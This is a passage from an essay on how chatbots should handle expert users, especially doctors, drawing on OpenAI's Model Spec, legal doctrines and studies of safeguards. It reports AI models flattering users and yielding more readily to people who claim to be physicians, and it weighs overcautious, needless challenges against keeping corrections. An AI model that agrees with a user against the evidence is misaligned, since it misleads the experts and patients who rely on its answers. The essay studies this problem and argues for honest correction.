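Under these rules, a hospital that builds its own chatbot can let it give staff definitive medical advice, but cannot let it encourage a doctor's delusions. The ordinary protection against flattery is fairly weak, because any user, expert or not, can switch it off by explicitly asking the chatbot to agree with her.

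OpenAI's sycophancy rule applies to users regardless of their training. On objective questions, the facts in an answer "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased", and the model should not change its position solely to agree with the user. It can still change its position for other reasons, such as a test result supplied by a doctor. It is less clear whether "I am a physician" counts as phrasing or as evidence.

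Three of OpenAI's examples show how what a user says about himself can affect the model's answer. A user who claims to run a small shop gets a list of common shoplifting methods, though without detailed instructions. When a user holds up a chainsaw and asks how it works, the model replies that it will assume he is new to chainsaws, since they haven't discussed his experience. The model should also consider how much skill the task demands. When a man describes himself and asks the model to change his vote, it declines to tailor its arguments to him, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate. An unverified claim can therefore affect the answer, but it counts for less when a lie would be dangerous. All three examples concern what help the user gets, not whether the model should accept a false belief.

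Another example shows how hard it can be to relax an access restriction without losing a correction. A user gets dizzy on standing up and asks what is wrong. The approved answer says that a drop in blood pressure is typical, then mentions dehydration, medication, and nerve and heart conditions. The disapproved answer simply diagnoses the drop in blood pressure. OpenAI wrote this rule to keep models from acting as licensed professionals, but it also ensures that users see other explanations. A developer who turned it off to give doctors a straight answer might also lose the list of alternatives. That would serve the doctor with the suspected thyroid problem especially badly, because she needs to see explanations other than the one she suspects.

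OpenAI has since revised the Spec, clarifying in August 2026 how models should handle false or unsupported premises. In October it reorganised the guidance around five underlying values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases. Expertise produces many difficult cases, because a good model has to take a specialist's opinion seriously without treating it as settled.

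The new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec includes a subsection on context. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. A user's profession is useful evidence of that kind. It suggests that she wants technical language and no reminders to see a doctor, but those preferences don't show whether she is right.

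A written rule also doesn't guarantee how a model will behave. On the day the new Spec came out, OpenAI updated GPT-6 in ChatGPT to reduce overly flattering language, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The change applied to Free, Go and signed-out users, while the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans stayed the same. That model may already have been less flattering, but a professional shouldn't assume that the model on a more expensive plan will disagree with her more.

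### Verified professionals and the law

For some dangerous subjects, OpenAI already gives more access to people it has vetted. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes two access tiers introduced in August 2026 for approved computer-security defenders, who use them to find and fix weaknesses in systems they have permission to test. Releasebot lists a life-science research model for which OpenAI must approve both the organisation and the individual user. Approval for one version of the product doesn't carry over to another. Vetting is a sensible way to relax an access restriction because a list of software vulnerabilities is equally useful to a defender and a thief, so the risk depends on who receives it.

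The arrangement doesn't imply that an approved biologist needs less correction, but a product for professionals can easily leave correction to the professional. In November 2026 OpenAI released versions of its models configured for healthcare, which can search a dedicated medical index and cite what they find. It said they "do not replace professional medical judgment". This is a reasonable warning against relying too much on the model, but it makes doctors responsible for catching the model's mistakes and doesn't cover who should catch the mistakes doctors make themselves.

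American law makes similar assumptions about experts. Under the "learned intermediary" doctrine, a prescription drug maker can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. Under the "sophisticated user" doctrine, a manufacturer may not have to warn professionals about a danger they should already know from their training. Both doctrines assume that trained people can use what they know, which is often reasonable and avoids unnecessary warnings.

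Neither doctrine fits the doctor with the thyroid complaint very well. A learned intermediary is useful because she stands between the company and the patient and can notice that a drug is wrong for him. When a doctor prescribes thyroid hormone for herself, she is also the patient, so nobody stands in between. The sophisticated user doctrine covers dangers the user already knows about. It gives a company a reason not to repeat that thyroid hormone can harm the heart, but no obvious reason to tell her that a poorly supported diagnosis is sound.

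US securities law lets "accredited" investors, who qualify mainly through wealth or income and sometimes through a professional licence, buy private investments that are closed to most of the public. Sellers still may not lie to them. Wealth is a crude measure of financial skill, but it is a good principle for chatbots too that users who qualify for wider access are still entitled to accurate information.

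### The case for lighter safeguards

Unlike a chatbot, an expert has to answer for her decisions. A doctor, for example, has examined the patient and could lose her licence if she is careless. Once she has considered the alternatives and chosen one, a chatbot that keeps reopening the question replaces the judgement of the person responsible with the caution of a distant company. When an expert alone bears the risk, as with her spare time or some decisions about her own health, she has the same right to take it as any other adult.

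Needless challenges are also a greater burden for experts, because experts are more often right. Suppose an expert makes 1,000 statements in her field, of which 5% are false, and a layperson makes 1,000, of which 30% are false. The chatbot challenges 80% of false statements and, by mistake, 10% of true ones. (These numbers are invented.)

| Out of 1,000 statements | Expert | Layperson |
|---|---|---|
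| False statements challenged | 40 | 240 |
| True statements challenged | 95 | 70 |
| Share of challenges that are mistaken | 70% | 23% |

The same chatbot would be usefully sceptical with the layperson, but most of its challenges to the expert would be mistaken. If she corrected every error it caught, the challenges would be worth having only if an uncorrected error did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a needless challenge (95 divided by 40). But an expert who finds that seven challenges in ten are mistaken will probably stop reading them carefully. If she accepted only one valid challenge in ten, as the dermatologists in Küper's experiment did, an error would have to do about 24 times as much harm as a needless challenge.

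Treating experts like everyone else can also waste what they know. In the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, models were much more likely to list the correct diagnosis when a clinician's own list contained it. A chatbot that disregarded every professional opinion would lose that information. A busy doctor who gets evasive answers to plain questions may also turn to a worse tool or rely on her memory.

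Safeguards can also insult users by doubting them. If a psychiatrist tells her chatbot that she once had depression, and it then asks about her mood whenever she disagrees with it, she can't win an argument, because arguing counts as evidence that she is ill. Patients have good reason to resent this from a human psychiatrist, and would have more reason to resent it from software that can't examine them and may have misread a joke.

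### The case for keeping correction

Most of this supports giving experts wider access and better corrections rather than agreeing with them. Respecting the doctor's autonomy means telling her the dose and letting her decide. Hiding an objection gives her no more choices and makes her less able to choose well. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's new Spec describes human agency as including the ability to understand, as well as to choose and act.

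A chatbot can object and still leave the decision to the user. In its 2025 guideline, OpenAI told models to mention a concern briefly and respectfully, then respect the user's decision once she understood the concern. In one example, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model replies that scientists disagree and that it isn't there to persuade him, without pretending to be convinced or lecturing him. A doctor could reasonably expect the same treatment, though the model should give her better arguments.

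Specific objections also do much to answer the complaint that safeguards insult experts. "Please consult a medical professional" is insulting to a doctor because it ignores what she knows. A colleague might instead ask, "Anaemia would also explain this, so have you had a blood count?", assuming that she will understand the answer. A chatbot that only praised her would be treating her as unable to cope with disagreement.

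The arithmetic about needless challenges is harder to answer, because it does justify challenging experts less often over minor mistakes, such as the date of a little-known paper. But a missed cancer on a scan does far more harm than 24 needless questions. The expert's column in the table is also based on only 5% of her statements being false. That may hold for the patients she sees every day, but her error rate could be much higher when she judges her own symptoms, and higher still in a subject she never studied. If so, her figures belong in or near the layperson's column.

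Some models already give in sooner to users who claim to be doctors. Correcting these users even less would make sense only if doctors were very good at catching errors that the chatbot shared, and the evidence on that is discouraging.

Experts therefore have a good case for being interrupted less often and in more technical terms, but a much weaker case for having a chatbot agree with them when it has grounds to object.

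### Three requests from one psychiatrist

Suppose a psychiatrist tells a chatbot that a patient taking lithium for bipolar disorder has become confused and shaky. She thinks his illness is returning and asks how far she can raise the dose. She needs a direct answer about doses because a vague one could harm him, so it makes sense for a company to allow direct answers once it has verified her licence. But confusion and tremor can also be signs of lithium poisoning, in which case a higher dose would be dangerous. The chatbot should say so at once and ask for his latest blood lithium level.

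The AI should mention poisoning even here, where the case for lighter safeguards is strongest. The clinician is working in her own field, she can examine the patient, and a blood test will soon show whether she is right. She probably thought of poisoning before she typed the question. But a reminder takes only a few seconds to read, and the patient could lose his kidneys or his life if the AI leaves it out. The patient also had no say in whether she should go without a second opinion, so her autonomy doesn't justify withholding one.

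The next evening she tells the chatbot that she has slept three hours a night for a week and has never felt better. She says she has treated mania for 20 years and knows this isn't it, and she asks for help resigning from the hospital to open her own clinic. Her expertise deserves the least weight here, even though it sounds most relevant, because mania can impair the judgement she would need to apply it to herself.

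OpenAI's 2025 rule on mania covers a similar message. An imaginary user feels wonderful after two nights without sleep, senses he is getting closer to universal truths, and wants a flight to Iceland the next day. In the approved reply, the model points out the lack of sleep and the sudden decision, and suggests talking to a mental-health professional or someone he trusts. The psychiatrist could reply that she is a mental-health professional herself. The chatbot would do better to suggest someone more specific, such as a colleague who saw her this week and doesn't work for her.

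However, it should not tell her that she is manic. Her behavior may have another explanation, such as a new baby or a job she has wanted to leave for years. It also should not treat her denial as a symptom. It can ask about things that don't depend on her opinion of her own health, such as how much she has spent this week and whether anyone has said that she seems different. It can also suggest waiting a few days before she sends the letter, since the delay would do little harm if she is well.

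Whether experts should have access to more information is a separate question. If a clinician asks what dose of a sleeping pill to take, the chatbot might give her the dose it would give for a patient, since she can find it in any reference book. But a licence to treat other people is a poor reason to help her treat herself, and a company could reasonably handle her request as it would anyone else's.

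A user with medical training might upload a new theory of gravity to a chatbot. The chatbot has little to restrict, because nobody can do much harm with the equations. Her training is evidence that she is intelligent and can read a scientific paper, but not that she can do the physics. The safeguard she needs is criticism. OpenAI wrote that a model asked to review someone's work should be a firm sounding board instead of "a sponge that doles out praise". The most useful criticism would be something she can check, such as a planet's orbit that her equations predict incorrectly.

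If the user were a physicist, the chatbot could skip the basics and go straight to the difficult objections. A physicist would need those objections as much as an amateur, because a new theory has no quick test and more of a physicist's reputation would depend on it. It would also be wrong to treat an amateur's theory as a sign of illness, since many people with odd ideas about physics are healthy.

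The three requests become harder to separate if the chatbot remembers them all. A sudden theory of gravity is more worrying after a week of little sleep, and a good friend would notice the connection. But the user may be dismayed if the chatbot brings up her sleep when she asks about gravity. A company that uses memory this way should tell users beforehand, and the chatbot should still engage with the equations.

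### Recording the expert's judgement first

Most proposals for helping experts catch mistakes have had little testing with chatbots, and apparently none with experts who already hold a false belief about themselves or their own work. There is some evidence about the individual parts of these proposals.

One proposal is to make the expert write down her judgement before she sees the AI's. This stops the AI's answer from shaping her first impression and leaves a record she can later compare with the outcome. But it may make her defend what she wrote. In Küper's experiment, the dermatologists answered first and then rarely changed their minds, even when the AI was right. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell how much of their reluctance came from answering first.

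Jackson and colleagues found only one study that compared the two orders. Clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation before making their own assessment, the opposite of what the proposal would predict. The study covered only one task, and the best order probably depends on whether the expert or the AI is more accurate. Protecting an expert's first answer helps when she is usually right but hurts when the AI is more accurate than she is.

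Recording the doctor's judgement helps only if the software hides it from the chatbot, because a sycophantic chatbot that sees the judgement will tend to agree with it.

### An analysis that ignores the user's view

The software could instead send the facts of a case to a fresh copy of the model, without the user's opinion or profession. The doctor would enter her symptoms, receive a list of possible causes, and only then compare it with her own diagnosis. Agreement would then be stronger evidence that she is right than agreement from a sycophantic chatbot. Hiding a correct diagnosis from the model can make its answer worse, but this does the doctor little harm because she already has that diagnosis.

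A bigger problem is that the facts a user chooses to report can reflect their opinion. If the doctor mentions only the symptoms that fit a thyroid problem, the description the model receives will be built around her diagnosis even though the diagnosis itself is left out. A fixed set of questions about sleep, mood and medication might help. The design is promising, but no one has tested whether it changes experts' minds.

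### Asking for evidence against the belief

Users can also ask a chatbot to argue against them, or a company can make it do so by default. In Ballarini and Sloman's experiment, considering competing interpretations helped numerate people accept a correct answer they disliked. This supports the idea, but the experiment required participants to consider the alternatives. A psychiatrist who is sure she isn't manic is unlikely to ask a chatbot to argue that she is.

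In Batista and Griffiths' guessing game, people found the hidden rule about twice as often when the examples came from a random list as when the chatbot chose them to contradict the guess. A number game is very different from a medical diagnosis, but the result is a reason to try the independent analysis before the devil's advocate.

People may also dislike being opposed, since Rathje's participants thought the chatbots that questioned their views were biased. A company that made its chatbot argue with everyone might lose the users who most needed to be challenged.

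The wording of a challenge could matter as much as its content. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which people followed an AI system's advice more often when it told them what to do than when it neutrally described the situation. Users might therefore find a neutral objection easier to dismiss, whether the AI is right or wrong. In another study they describe, showing clinicians how certain the AI was improved their diagnoses overall but made them worse when the reported certainty was high. Neither study involved an AI system that adjusted its answers to please the user. Such a system's statements of high certainty could be especially misleading.

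### Sending the expert to a colleague

A chatbot can also suggest that the doctor see a colleague. Some doctors defer to patients who are also doctors, so the chatbot could advise her to describe her symptoms first and save her own diagnosis for the end. This advice is easy to give, but nobody seems to have tested whether doctors follow it when it comes from a chatbot, or whether their colleagues then catch more mistakes.

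It would be better for a chatbot to apply safeguards based on the kind of decision, such as a doctor starting herself on a long-term drug, than to wait until it disagrees with her. Waiting for disagreement would miss the errors they share. A hospital could apply this rule to all its doctors so that nobody felt singled out.

### Checking credentials

A licence check confirms that a user is a doctor, which makes it a good basis for giving her wider access. The company could also put her verified profession in the chatbot's standing instructions, which might reduce sycophancy. In tests by Christophe and colleagues, most models gave way less often when the user's profession was stated there than when it was stated in the chat. However, those tests used simulated users, and the same change may not work as well on other models.

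Verifying a user's licence settles only one of the model's uncertainties. The model would also need to know whose illness the user is discussing, which a licence number doesn't show. In the earlier invented example, the opinion of a specialist who is right 80% of the time should have raised the model's estimate from 30% to 63%. If she were judging her own illness and were right only 60% of the time, her opinion should raise the estimate to just 39%, even with a verified licence.

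### Watching for risky use

Another approach is to base safeguards on how people use a chatbot instead of who they are. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that companies detect unusually intense use and prompt those users to take a break or sleep. They also want chatbots to explain when and why such safeguards start. They link lower AI literacy to greater vulnerability, but their warning signs would apply to any user. Ms. A, the medical professional who spent a sleepless night talking to ChatGPT about her dead brother, might have triggered a prompt to rest despite knowing a lot about language models.

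Olisaeloka and colleagues acknowledge that strategies for preventing AI-associated psychosis still need testing. Doctors would be a difficult group to start with, because a doctor who opens a chatbot at two, three and four in the morning may be losing touch with reality, or she may be on call and looking up doses. If she is on call, a prompt to go to bed would annoy her, and she might turn the feature off. The prompt could depend on what she asks instead of the time, and not appear during a run of short questions about patients.
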